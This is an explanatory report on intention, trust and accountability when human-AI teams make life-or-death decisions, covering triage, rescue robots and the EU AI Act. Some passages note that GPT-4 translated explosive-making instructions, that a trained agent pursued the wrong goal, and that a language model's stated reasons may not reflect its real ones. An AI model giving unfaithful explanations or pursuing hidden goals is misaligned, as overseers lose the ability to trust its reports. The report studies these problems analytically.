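The theory assumes that both sides always maximise expected value and that people can put numbers on their uncertainty. Real people and AI systems rarely fit this description. The paper also suggests that people could learn whether to delegate by trying it repeatedly, but notes that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise. In a hospital, for example, patients could die while staff find out whether the software is good enough.

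### How dividing the cases can fail

The same reasoning can test the idea of giving routine cases to the machine and sensitive ones to a person. Suppose a shift includes 80 routine decisions and 20 sensitive ones. A mistake is a decision that the person in charge would reject after time to think. Each mistake has a weight of 1 in a routine case and 5 in a sensitive one. The person makes mistakes in 10% of each kind. The machine makes mistakes in 5% of routine cases and 30% of sensitive ones.

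| Arrangement | Expected cost of mistakes |
|---|---|
| The person decides everything | 8 + 10 = 18 |
| The machine decides everything | 4 + 30 = 34 |
| They divide the cases, and the machine recognises every sensitive one | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| They divide the cases, but the machine misses half of the sensitive ones | 4 + 5 + 15 = 24 |
| They divide the cases correctly, but the person now makes mistakes in 15% of the sensitive ones | 4 + 15 = 19 |

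Dividing cases between a person and a machine works best if the machine recognises the sensitive ones and the person handles them as well as before. If the machine misses more than a fifth of the sensitive cases, having the person decide every case works better.

A machine that underestimates how sensitive a case is won't refer it to a person. The rescue formula, for instance, has no term for the victim's age or the firefighter's exhaustion, so the robot gives the same rating whether the victim is a child or an adult. The person can overrule the robot, but only after noticing that something is wrong. The 27% figure suggests that people often don't step in, and automation bias could make this worse. In 2020, van der Waa and colleagues predicted that supervisors with too little to do would become distracted or drowsy and miss moral decisions, which the machine would then make by default.

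Lowering the threshold catches more of these cases but gives the person more work. With the cautious robot, participants' sense of being in control was the weakest of the five parts of the control score in 26% of cases, compared with 12% with the autonomous robot. The researchers attribute this to the greater mental effort of making more decisions. The person may also have work beyond the cases the machine hands over, since most of the health professionals felt they had to watch the machine's patients as well as their own.

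A person who gets only the hardest cases may also be unprepared for them. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver has neither the time nor the awareness to act well, and may still be blamed. A surgeon on standby would have the same problem if a robot handed over a decision about heavy bleeding, because the patient might die before anyone could explain the situation.

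To prepare for triage decisions, a doctor has to follow how fast patients are arriving and how many beds are left, so they can judge whether to keep a bed free for someone who may need it more. A doctor who sees only the cases the machine can't separate may lose track of both. This might be why advice from the machine seems to have saved more patients than dividing the cases between doctor and machine, although differences between the sets of patients could also explain it.

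To find the sensitive cases a machine misses, hospitals would also have to give people a random sample of the cases it keeps, because the missed ones aren't among those it hands over. In the invented example, a machine that misses half of the sensitive cases keeps 90 decisions per shift, 10 of them sensitive. A sample of ten would contain only about one of those, so it could take many shifts to find out how often the machine fails to hand over a sensitive case.

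## What intention adds to the judgement of a harmful decision

When a decision costs someone's life, people usually ask what the decision-maker was trying to do as well as what happened. Suppose a rescue robot finds three wounded soldiers on a battlefield, Ana in one place and Ben and Carl in another. In the shortage case, the robot has time to bring in either Ana or the other two before shelling resumes. It brings in Ben and Carl, and Ana dies. In the decoy case, an enemy gunner fires at whoever he can see. The robot could drag Ana behind a wall, but the gunner would then turn on Ben and Carl and kill them. It leaves Ana in view so that he keeps firing at her while it brings in the others, and she dies. (Both cases are invented.)

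A score that counts survivors is the same for both decisions. The robot also leaves Ana where she is both times, so the decisions don't differ in whether it kills her or lets her die. Many people would still judge the decoy case more harshly, because the danger to Ana protects the others there, while her death in the shortage case helps nobody.

### The doctrine of double effect

The traditional explanation of this difference is the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that killing an attacker can be justified if the defender intends only to save their own life. In a common modern version, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible on four conditions:

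1. The act itself is good or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a serious enough reason to accept the bad effect.

The robot's decision seems to meet all four conditions of the doctrine of double effect in the shortage case and to fail the third in the decoy case. In the Catholic tradition, the ban on killing an innocent person as a means is absolute. In other versions of the doctrine, such a killing can be permissible, but it needs a stronger justification than causing a death as a side effect.

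Calling a death a side effect doesn't excuse it. The encyclopedia points out that a doctor may not treat kidney stone pain with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the doctor wants only to relieve it. Plausible versions of the doctrine also require people to look for less harmful alternatives.

The doctrine has trouble separating means from side effects, which philosophers call the problem of closeness. The robot's defenders could argue that it only needed the gunner to fire at Ana, since the plan would have worked even if every shot had missed. Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether someone deliberately involves the victim because the victim's involvement is useful. This test covers the decoy case even if nobody wanted Ana dead. But it also covers a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades, an act most people admire.

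Judgements about intention may also depend on the moral judgements they are supposed to support. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. In the encyclopedia's example, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a track worker, either to save five people or to spare a rare wildflower. The worker's death has the same role in both plans, but people may say that only the person saving the flower intended it.

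T. M. Scanlon rejects the doctrine's central claim in Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*. One of his examples is close to the robot's situation. A hospital has enough of a drug to save either one very ill patient or five others, and may give it to the five. In a variant, the five need organs, and the hospital could withhold the drug so that the one patient dies in time to provide them. Everyone Scanlon asked thought this was wrong. He thinks it is wrong because the need for organs doesn't justify an exception to the duty to treat the patient, whatever the hospital intends. Similarly, if a commander asked a prime minister whether a planned air raid was permissible, it would be odd for the prime minister to reply that it depended on the intentions behind the raid. Scanlon thinks intentions matter mainly when we judge afterwards how someone made a decision.

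Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, replies that critics have detached the doctrine from the natural-law theory that makes sense of it. On this theory, choosing something shapes a person's character in a way that merely accepting it does not. Every choice also neglects or damages something of value, so an absolute ban can apply only to what people intend. The argument about character doesn't obviously apply to a robot, though it might apply to an officer who approves using decoys. The argument about unavoidable harm applies to machines too, since any triage system leaves someone worse off.

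A designer could forbid decoys without settling this dispute. The software could reject any plan that would fail if the abandoned person were not there. If Ana had never been on the battlefield, the robot would still have saved Ben and Carl in the shortage case, but the decoy plan would have failed.

### Defining a machine's intention

Researchers disagree about whether a machine can intend anything. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) uses a well-known definition of intention as "choice with commitment". An agent with an intention looks for ways to achieve it and tracks whether it is succeeding, but need not intend every side effect it expects. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers a legal definition, under which people intend a result if they want it, believe that their act might cause it, and act because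 of that belief. A program that learns from rewards could be said to want what its training rewards, but it is harder to say that it believes anything if it has no model of the world and has only learned which actions tend to lead to rewards. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that one textbook calls the search for a formal definition of intention "the road to hell", and that researchers still haven't agreed on one.

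Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, base their definition on a counterfactual: would the agent have acted the same way if its action made no difference to the outcome? In simplified form, the test has four steps:

1. List the options, what the agent expects from each, and how much it values those results.
2. Pick one outcome of the option it chose, and suppose that this outcome will happen whatever the agent does.
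3. Check whether another option would now be at least as good for the agent. If so, it chose as it did in order to affect that outcome.
4. If only a combination of outcomes passes, use the smallest combination that does. This keeps out accidental side effects.

An extra condition applies when the result of an action is uncertain. A surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death, because survival was the better possible result.

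Suppose the robot values every survivor equally and the gunner never misses. The robot's actual choice leaves two survivors in both cases. The alternative is to bring in Ana in the shortage case and to drag her behind the wall in the decoy case.

| Case | Outcome that happens anyway | Survivors under the alternative | Did the robot act to bring this about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage | Ben and Carl live | 3 | Yes |
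| Shortage | Ana dies | 0 | No |
| Decoy | Ben and Carl live | 3 | Yes |
| Decoy | The gunner fires at Ana | 2 | Yes |
| Decoy | Ana dies | 0 | No |

By this test, the decoy robot intends the gunner to fire at Ana but doesn't intend her death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get a similar result for a version of the trolley problem in which hitting one person stops the trolley before it reaches five others. The result changes if the model has a single variable for "the gunner kills Ana" instead of separate ones for the shooting and the death. Holding that variable fixed leaves two survivors under the alternative, so the robot intends her death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model. The answer to the problem of closeness therefore depends on which variables the modeller chooses, and a manufacturer could make its robot look better by separating the shooting from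 the death. Evaluators can avoid this by counting exposure to gunfire as a harm in itself.

The intention we attribute to someone also depends on which alternatives we compare their choice with. In another of their examples, a man can save two people and ruin his new shoes, save one person and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. He saves one person. If we compare this only with doing nothing, he intends to save that person, but if we also compare it with saving two, he intends to protect his shoes as well. Evaluators who compare a robot's choices only with inaction could similarly miss its tendency to protect itself.

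Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness without using intention. They calculate how much more likely the chosen act made the harm than an alternative would have, and reduce that figure if the alternative would have burdened the agent. In both cases, Ana was certain to die under the robot's choice and certain to live under the alternative, so the figure before any reduction is 1. Someone who thinks the decoy robot did something worse needs a further reason, such as the doctrine of double effect.

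### Inferring intention from behaviour

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found that the 2018 definition can attribute the wrong intentions. Their example is an app that picks videos to maximise viewing time and gets its best result when the user falls asleep with the app running. Under the 2018 definition, the only "watching" the app intends is the user sleeping while videos play, although the app can't influence whether the user falls asleep. Ward and colleagues revised the definition so that an agent can only intend outcomes it believes its decision affects.

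They also propose a test that doesn't require access to the agent's beliefs. Researchers guarantee an outcome in advance and see whether the agent changes what it does. For example, they could give the decoy robot a smokescreen that hides Ben and Carl from the gunner. If the robot then drags Ana behind the wall, it had left her in view to keep the gunner from firing at Ben and Carl. If it still leaves her in view, it had some other reason, or its software had never considered moving her.

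Ward and colleagues tried this on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. This suggests that its first answer was meant to get the user to seek help.

Another trial shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, the added sentence, by naming the explosive, changed how the model interpreted the request or weighed helpfulness against harm. Ward and colleagues proved that their behavioural test agrees with their definition only for agents that choose the best option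 in every altered situation, and they are unsure how well this describes language models. Their framework also covers only a single decision or a policy chosen in advance.

Both definitions leave out what lawyers call indirect intent, which covers almost certain side effects. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. By that standard, the robot intends Ana's death in the shortage case too, if it was certain that she would die.

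### The designer's purpose, the operator's aim and the system's goal

The statement "the system intended to save the most lives" might describe what its designers wanted, what its operator wanted, or what the software was pursuing. Ward and colleagues discuss a program trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When researchers moved it, the program ignored it and ran to the end. The designers wanted the program to collect coins, but it had learned to reach the end of the level, and nobody could see the difference while the coin was always there. Training with coins in many places corrected this.

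The same could happen in a rescue. Suppose the robot's designers want as many soldiers as possible to survive, and the commander wants Ben and Carl brought in first because the enemy is closest to them. The robot has learned in exercises to go to the largest group. Each of these aims would explain why it left Ana. The next day, one soldier is dying and two others nearby have sprained ankles. The robot goes to the two with sprained ankles because they are the larger group.

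The system also has to work out what the operator wants, which can change during an emergency. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) proposes a test of this ability in which a language model suggests an intention that would explain someone's behaviour, then reasons from it. That reasoning can go wrong if the suggested intention relies on an outdated assumption.

As an invented example, a fire commander has put victims first, then learns that the floor is weakening and decides to protect the crew. She is too busy to announce this, but cancels the robot's order to send a firefighter into an office. The robot started out 95% sure that victims come first. It expects her to cancel such an order 10% of the time if they do, perhaps because a corridor is blocked, and 90% of the time if the crew comes first. It therefore calculates:

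chance that victims still come first = (0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 68%

The robot infers that the commander probably hasn't changed her priorities and sends a firefighter into the next office. A second cancellation would lower that probability to 19%, but by then the firefighter may be on the weak floor. Until its estimate reflects her new priorities, the robot fails the tracking condition for meaningful human control because it responds to a reason she no longer has. A robot that updated faster might make the opposite mistake and interpret her response to one blocked corridor as a change in priorities. Asking her would take a few seconds and could prevent both errors.

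### How people judge a machine's reasons

In a master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Trust and moral trade-offs in human-robot teams (HRTs)*, Hennekens (2022) tested whether a teammate's stated intention affects trust. The study paired participants with a virtual partner, either human or robot, for two military missions. Halfway through, the partner made a harmful decision and then explained it. One explanation revealed utilitarian reasoning and a lack of benevolence, and the other revealed duty-based reasoning and a lack of competence. Trust recovered more easily after the explanation that revealed a lack of competence. It made no difference whether the partner was a human or a robot.

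Hennekens advises caution about disclosing utilitarian reasoning, but the experiment can't show that utilitarianism was the problem, because the explanations differed both in their moral theory and in whether the partner seemed uncaring or incompetent. People may simply forgive a mistake more easily than a deliberate sacrifice. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compares harm from a wrong assessment, such as misjudging a threat, with harm from a choice, such as taking a faster route over a safer one.

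Other experiments compare blame for acting with blame for doing nothing. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) compared moral judgements of humans and robots in two online experiments with 316 people. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz) reported three further studies, using a dilemma in which sacrificing one person saves four. People blamed a human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot more for doing nothing. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz) describes parallel patterns of blame in the United States and Japan.

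However, people don't always want robots to save the greater number. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 people on rescues in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim than for rescuing two people who were to blame for the accident. The earlier results may therefore be due more to impatience with a robot that does nothing than to a preference for utilitarian robots.

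These results would not explain why people might judge the decoy robot more harshly, because the robot leaves Ana where she is in both cases. The experiments mainly measured blame, not what people thought the robot intended. Scheutz and Malle asked about blame and wrongness separately because the two judgements differ. Perceived intention may differ from both.

The same limit applies to *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract. It reports two experiments in which 780 people read about an AI triage system that wrongly gave a patient low priority, after which the patient died. People held the AI about equally responsible whether a nurse had to approve its decisions, could step in when necessary, or had no control. Poor design increased the blame people put on the hospital's IT staff and board, but not on the AI or the nurse. Nobody in the story wanted the patient to die, so the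 results concern blame for a mistake. A similar experiment could vary the AI's aim, for example by having it give the patient low priority to keep a bed free for someone else.

### Recording and stating the aim

The reason to record a system's aim is clearest after an accident. Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that its software had detected her six seconds before the impact. To avoid braking for false alarms, the designers had made the system suppress emergency braking unless the safety driver intervened, and the driver was not paying attention. With a record of that purpose, investigators could look at the design decision as well as the driver. Parks wants systems to log their data so that a person can explain what happened, apologise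 and make changes.

Records also help people check a system against a moral rule. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) puts the doctrine into formal logic. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) explains that developers can use the formal version either to build a system that follows the doctrine or to verify an existing one. Both uses require a description of the system's goals and the means it uses to reach them.

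Stating a reason honestly can damage trust, as Hennekens's results suggest, but hiding it because people would object takes away their chance to object. It also gives developers an incentive to attach kinder explanations to the same decisions. Kox and Kerstholt found that trust in an artificial teammate recovered significantly after a failure only if its apology expressed regret, and recovered more if it also gave an explanation. This suggests that a robot that leaves Ana as a decoy could regain trust by expressing regret and blaming a lack of time.

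A more basic objection is that a stated reason may not be the one that produced the decision, even if nobody meant to deceive. In the Dutch triage experiment, the reason is known exactly, because the formula's score determines where each patient goes. A language model's explanation, by contrast, is more generated text. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers don't know what goals, if any, to attribute to these models, and that in conversation there is no clear line between a model's actions and its statements. If a model's first explanation is that there was no time to save Ana, and its second is that she was useful as a decoy, the contradiction doesn't reveal which reason was real. Systems that act as well as talk provide more evidence, because their actions can contradict their statements.

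Investigators can test a stated reason by running the decision again without it. If a robot reports that it left Ana for lack of time, they can simulate the same rescue with plenty of time. If it still leaves her, the reason was false or incomplete. GPT-4's response to the explosives request suggests trying several versions, in case the change affects more than they intended. These tests require a log of the facts the system had, the options it considered, the operator's latest instructions and the explanation it gave.

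A stated aim can be useful during an emergency even if it doesn't fully explain the system's behaviour. If the firefighting robot had displayed "victims first" when the commander cancelled its order, she could have corrected the robot before it sent anyone into the next office.

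## Who is accountable when a human-AI team causes harm

Knowing what a system was trying to do doesn't settle who has to answer for the harm it causes. Suppose an emergency department uses software to rank patients as they arrive. A woman comes in with nausea and an aching back. She is having a heart attack, but the software rates her as low priority, the triage nurse accepts the rating, and she dies after three hours in the waiting room. (This case is invented.)

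People who ask who was responsible for her death may mean several things. They may want to know what caused it. The causes include the rating, the nurse's decision to accept it, and the staff shortage that made the wait so long. A machine can be a cause, and a cause need not be anyone's fault. Blame requires fault, and on most philosophical accounts only people can be to blame. The hospital also owes the family an explanation, even if nobody did anything wrong. Finally, a court may find someone liable, which means they have to pay compensation or face punishment.

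In *Bad, mad and cooked*, a chapter on military human-AI teams, Devitt (2022) adds role responsibility, which concerns whose job it was to address the problem. If the hospital had a safety officer responsible for checking which patients the software missed, that officer failed in a duty, though they never saw the woman or her rating.

### Knowledge and control

A person is to blame for a harm only if they knew enough about what they were doing and had enough control over it. *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (Walker-Munro and Assaad, 2022) divides control into having a suitable alternative and being free to choose it. In one of the paper's invented cases, sensor drones misclassify a convoy carrying refugees as military, and a pilot attacks it. In another, a warship's defence system correctly assesses an approaching allied fighter as harmless, but the captain thinks it is about to attack and shoots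 it down. The pilot did not know the convoy was carrying refugees, while the captain had the system's correct assessment and could have held fire.

Ignorance is no excuse if the person is responsible for it. If the pilot had skipped a briefing on how often the drones misclassify vehicles, he would be partly to blame. Devitt distinguishes recklessness, in which someone can foresee a harm and does nothing to prevent it, from negligence, in which someone doesn't consider the probable harm.

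With some details added, the triage case might look like this:

| Person | What they knew | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | The patient's symptoms and a colour on the screen, without reasons | The rating, but only by phoning a senior doctor |
| Hospital managers | A report from the developer that the software often misses heart attacks without chest pain | The cutoffs, the staff's training and the rule about phoning |
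| Developer | That the training data included few such patients | The data and the warnings, but not how the hospital used the software |

The managers meet both conditions best. They were reckless if they read the report and did nothing, and negligent if they never opened it. The nurse had only a little knowledge and control. She would be more to blame if she had noticed that the woman was grey and sweating but trusted the colour anyway.

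Walker-Munro and Assaad explain that a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and usually a guilty state of mind. In a civil case, the family would generally have to show only that someone probably breached a duty of care and so caused the death. Civil courts mainly aim to compensate the victim, who may not care whether the cause was malice or carelessness. The family could therefore win compensation even if nobody had committed a crime.

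### The responsibility gap

In some cases nobody may meet the conditions for blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because people can't fairly be held responsible for behaviour they could not sufficiently control. Suppose the triage software keeps learning from the hospital's records, and last month it began to treat back pain as a sign that a patient can wait. No developer wrote that rule, no manager approved it, and the nurse had no way of seeing it.

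One reply is that people had earlier chosen to let the software keep learning while in use and decided how often to test it. They may have understood and controlled these choices well, even if they could not predict the rule about back pain. This reply closes many gaps in accountability, but not all. A hospital could test its software every week by a sensible method and still lose a patient between tests without having done anything wrong.

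Even careful surgeons sometimes lose patients, so deaths for which nobody is to blame are not new. After such a death, the hospital can still explain to the family what happened and change its testing, and a legislature can require payment to them without proof of fault. Having nobody to blame is most troubling for people who think a wrongful death calls for someone to condemn, as critics of autonomous weapons often do.

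### The moral crumple zone

People may also be unfairly blamed for failures they could not fully control. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this as a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, the nearest operator protects the organisation and its technology by taking the blame.

Devitt applies the idea to the fatal Uber crash of 2018. Uber had suppressed the car's emergency braking and, the year before the crash, had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. This left the driver alone for long stretches with a car that rarely made mistakes. The software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The driver, who was on her phone, faced criminal charges, but Uber did not.

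The safety driver deserves some of the blame, because she could have stopped the car if she had been watching the road. But Uber should have expected her attention to wander. Researchers have studied this problem since the Second World War, when British radar operators missed more signals the longer they kept watch. A person who deserves some blame can still be a crumple zone if they also take blame that belongs to others.

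Devitt's military example is the 2015 US attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The military disciplined 12 of the 16 personnel involved, but nobody higher up took responsibility for the systems of people and technology behind the attack. The example fits imperfectly because the 12 included a general as well as the aircrew.

### Many hands

The usual reply to both problems is that everyone who shaped the outcome can share responsibility, including designers, buyers, commanders and operators. Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that militaries too often blame civilian deaths on a few "bad apples" who kill on purpose or "mad apples" who have snapped, when many such deaths are a predictable result of rules of engagement and standard procedures. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good soldiers whose organisation has put them in situations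 where they can't make good decisions.

Santoro, in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?*, puts more of the responsibility on designers. In his example, a police dispatch system sends too many officers to minority neighbourhoods. Overriding it one call at a time leaves the cause in place, so he wants accountability to follow the chain of design decisions, including the choice of data and the definition of risk. After any failure, he would ask why the design process had not anticipated it. Sometimes there is a good reason. For example, the designers of the US lung score learned about part of its blood-type problem only after hospitals began using it. Santoro accepts that managers have to keep watching the results.

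Sharing responsibility creates what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands in a 1996 article on computing. Suppose a woman dies, and ten people each made a decision without which she would have lived. Each can truthfully say that nine others could have saved her. If they split the blame equally, each would get a tenth, and none would have much reason to act differently next time. Nissenbaum listed three more obstacles to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it.

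But one person's blame doesn't have to reduce another's. If two people together push a third off a bridge, neither is only half to blame. Civil law can work similarly. In an English judgment that Walker-Munro and Assaad quote, people who cause damage together are "jointly and severally liable", so the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. Under such a rule, the woman's family could claim the full amount from the hospital, which could then argue with the developer about their shares.

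Crawford would also blame the organisation itself. Critics reply that an organisation can't be a moral agent because it can't feel guilt or shame. But it can still explain its actions, pay compensation and change its procedures, which may matter more to the family than whether it feels anything. The risk is that a hospital pays compensation while the managers who ignored the report keep their jobs and continue to work the same way.

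### Whether people hide behind machines

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people assigned more responsibility for a mistake to an employee who worked with an AI system than to one who worked with a colleague. This finding runs against the common fear that people will use decision support to avoid responsibility. In four online experiments, 1,801 participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either an AI system or a colleague. An audit found that the pair had made a mistake, but the story didn't reveal which of them had made it. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more for the employee. Some imagined that they were the employee, and others judged someone else.

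| Experiment | Mistake | Judging | Score with an AI partner | Score with a human partner | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Discriminatory lending | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602 people) | Falsified financial information | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296 people) | Loans that clients could not repay | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
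| 4 (601 people) | Discriminatory lending | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Discriminatory lending | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The effect size is the difference in standard deviations. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. (A table in the paper gives 65.6 instead of 64.6 for the falsified information, but the paper's other statistics fit the lower figure.)

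In every comparison, participants assigned the employee more responsibility when the partner was an AI than when it was a human. In the first experiment, however, people with an AI partner still put themselves slightly below the midpoint, so they did not accept most of the responsibility. In the fourth experiment, participants with an AI partner still held themselves less responsible than another employee in the same position, giving themselves 55.6 and the other employee 64.1.

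Nyilasy and colleagues think people hold the human responsible because they see the AI as less free to choose. In the second experiment, ratings of the partners' autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point overall difference. The results did not support two other explanations, that working with AI threatens people's self-worth or that people think AI lacks a mind.

The sliders may have produced some of the effect. They let participants assign responsibility only to the employee or the partner. Participants who blamed the bank or the software's developer couldn't say so, and if they also thought a machine can't be to blame, they had to move the slider towards the employee. The experiments may therefore show that people won't blame a machine, not that they willingly accept responsibility for its mistakes. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and every scenario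 involved a bank.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 274 people did a task instead of imagining one. Participants watched ten simulated flights of a delivery drone. Each time the drone got into trouble, they had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. The screen always showed six actions, but depending on the group, an AI left six, four, two or one of them available and greyed out any others as unsafe. On the last flight, the drone crashed whatever the participant did.

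People with only one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from each other. The paper's test statistic implies that the number of actions accounts for about 36% of the variation in people's ranked ratings of their own responsibility (98.87 divided by 273), a large effect. The same calculation gives only 4% for their ratings of the AI's responsibility. The abstract reports no change in the AI ratings, but the results show a small difference between having one action and having six.

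People with one action had almost nothing to decide, so they were right to feel less responsible and don't seem to have been hiding from responsibility. More surprisingly, people with more actions felt responsible after a crash that none of their choices could have prevented. Past mistakes may explain part of the gap. People with one action were more accurate in the first nine flights, so they had fewer crashes of their own to feel bad about.

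In the same experiment, removing some of the unsafe actions did not make people more accurate. Removing every choice did, but it also made them feel less responsible. A designer could restore that feeling by offering choices that make no difference, but Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". An operator who had only pseudo-choices would feel responsible, and look responsible to an investigator, without having any control.

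The two studies give little support to the fear that people will use machines to avoid responsibility when they share the work. The fear is more plausible when the machine makes the decision. The health professionals in the Dutch triage trial felt little responsibility for an autonomous machine's results, and the Belgian cadets felt slightly less responsible with an AI's help. But nobody in the 2026 studies could lose a job or face a lawsuit, and people who could might accept less responsibility.

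For employers, the immediate risk may be that staff take too much blame. Nyilasy and colleagues note that companies often urge people to "own the outcome" when they use AI, which may reinforce people's existing tendency to do this. They suggest that employers teach staff when to question or escalate a recommendation, and let them report near misses without fear of punishment.

### Interviews and risk assessments

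Hospitals and militaries can look for these problems before anyone gets hurt. One way is the critical decision method, an established interview technique in which researchers take someone back through a difficult decision step by step. Devitt adds prompts about responsibility, freedom and capability, such as "At what decision points did you feel responsible?" With the other prompts, researchers ask when the person stopped feeling responsible, when they felt free to apply their own considerations, and whether they had the necessary skills and knowledge. The triage nurse might answer that she felt responsible until the hospital made her phone a doctor to change a rating, which is a rule that managers could change.

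Devitt does not test the prompts but recommends using them alongside measures of how well operators understand their situation. The drone experiment suggests that the prompts would not be enough alone, because people can feel responsible for something they could not have changed. Interviewers also need to establish what the person could have known and done.

Another risk is moral injury, the psychological harm of taking part in something that violates one's own moral beliefs. Devitt thinks work with AI can cause it by making an operator a crumple zone or an "extreme moral witness", who sees the people they harm so closely that the work becomes unbearable. Devitt cites a 2019 air force study in which about 6% of drone pilots had post-traumatic stress disorder, but stresses that most remote pilots have neither the disorder nor moral injury.

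Devitt adapts a scorecard from the workplace safety regulator in New South Wales, Australia, to assess such risks in advance. It covers workers' wellbeing and safety, and oversight of the system, from the first idea to everyday use. One entry is about overconfidence, as when an organisation stops prioritising safety measures after a six-month trial without an incident. Another is about use outside the intended purpose. Devitt's example is a military that designs a surveillance tool to spot civilians near a target, then uses it to target everyone who moves in the area.

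Devitt also suggests that AI could limit how much disturbing material each operator sees, or spread it across a team. This might protect operators, but it could also take away knowledge they need to decide well. For example, if a hospital never told its triage nurses which of their patients had died, the nurses would be spared distress but would keep making the same mistake.

### Logs, owners and appeals

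A decision log can help investigators reconstruct a system's aim, but to assign responsibility they also need to know what the people involved knew and could do. In the triage case, the log should record who set the cutoffs and what error rates they knew about at the time. It should also record what the nurse saw, how long she had, and what it would have taken to overrule the software. If the log contains only "rating accepted by nurse", the hospital could more easily blame her.

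Devitt has a similar worry about a defence platform that the software company Palantir marketed in 2023 for use with language models. Palantir promised a secure record of what operators and the AI did, but its public material left operators responsible for the decisions without explaining how they could check the model's output.

Someone should also be responsible for the weights. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models asks companies to assign four kinds of responsibility for serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), companies also have to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code doesn't cover triage software, but a hospital could copy the arrangement. Its medical director could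 own the weights and cutoffs and answer to the board, while analysts count missed cases and an auditor checks the whole process. Without the money and data to correct the weights, the director would take the blame for harm they couldn't prevent.

People affected by a decision need a way to contest it, and in an emergency it has to work within minutes. A patient or relative could ask for a second assessment from someone who has not seen the software's rating, but only if they know that software ranked the patient. This route also favours people who are confident enough to complain, so the hospital might need to reassess some patients automatically, such as everyone who has waited more than an hour. An appeal against a power shutoff could hardly succeed during a storm, so customers need a say in the rules beforehand and a way to complain afterwards.

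### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act imposes most of its duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that these include systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch or prioritise emergency responders, or triage emergency patients. Such systems remain high-risk even when a person makes the decision. For example, the European Commission's *Essential Services* treats software that identifies life-threatening calls in a queue as high-risk even if a call-taker decides whom to answer first. Software that only transcribes calls is not high-risk. Nor is a system that only models how a wildfire may spread, though one that recommends where to send staff during the fire is.

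Emergency-department software belongs to this category if it prioritises patients without making a clinical assessment. If it does make one, it may count as a medical device and be high-risk under the Act's separate rules for regulated products. These boundaries could still change, since the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) says its examples are provisional and not exhaustive.

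The European Commission's *AI Act* also lists safety components in critical infrastructure whose failure could endanger people's lives or health. Software that switches off power lines to prevent fires could plausibly qualify, because preventing fires is a safety function. It is less clear whether a tool that only minimises the cost of an outage would. The Act does not cover battlefield triage, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

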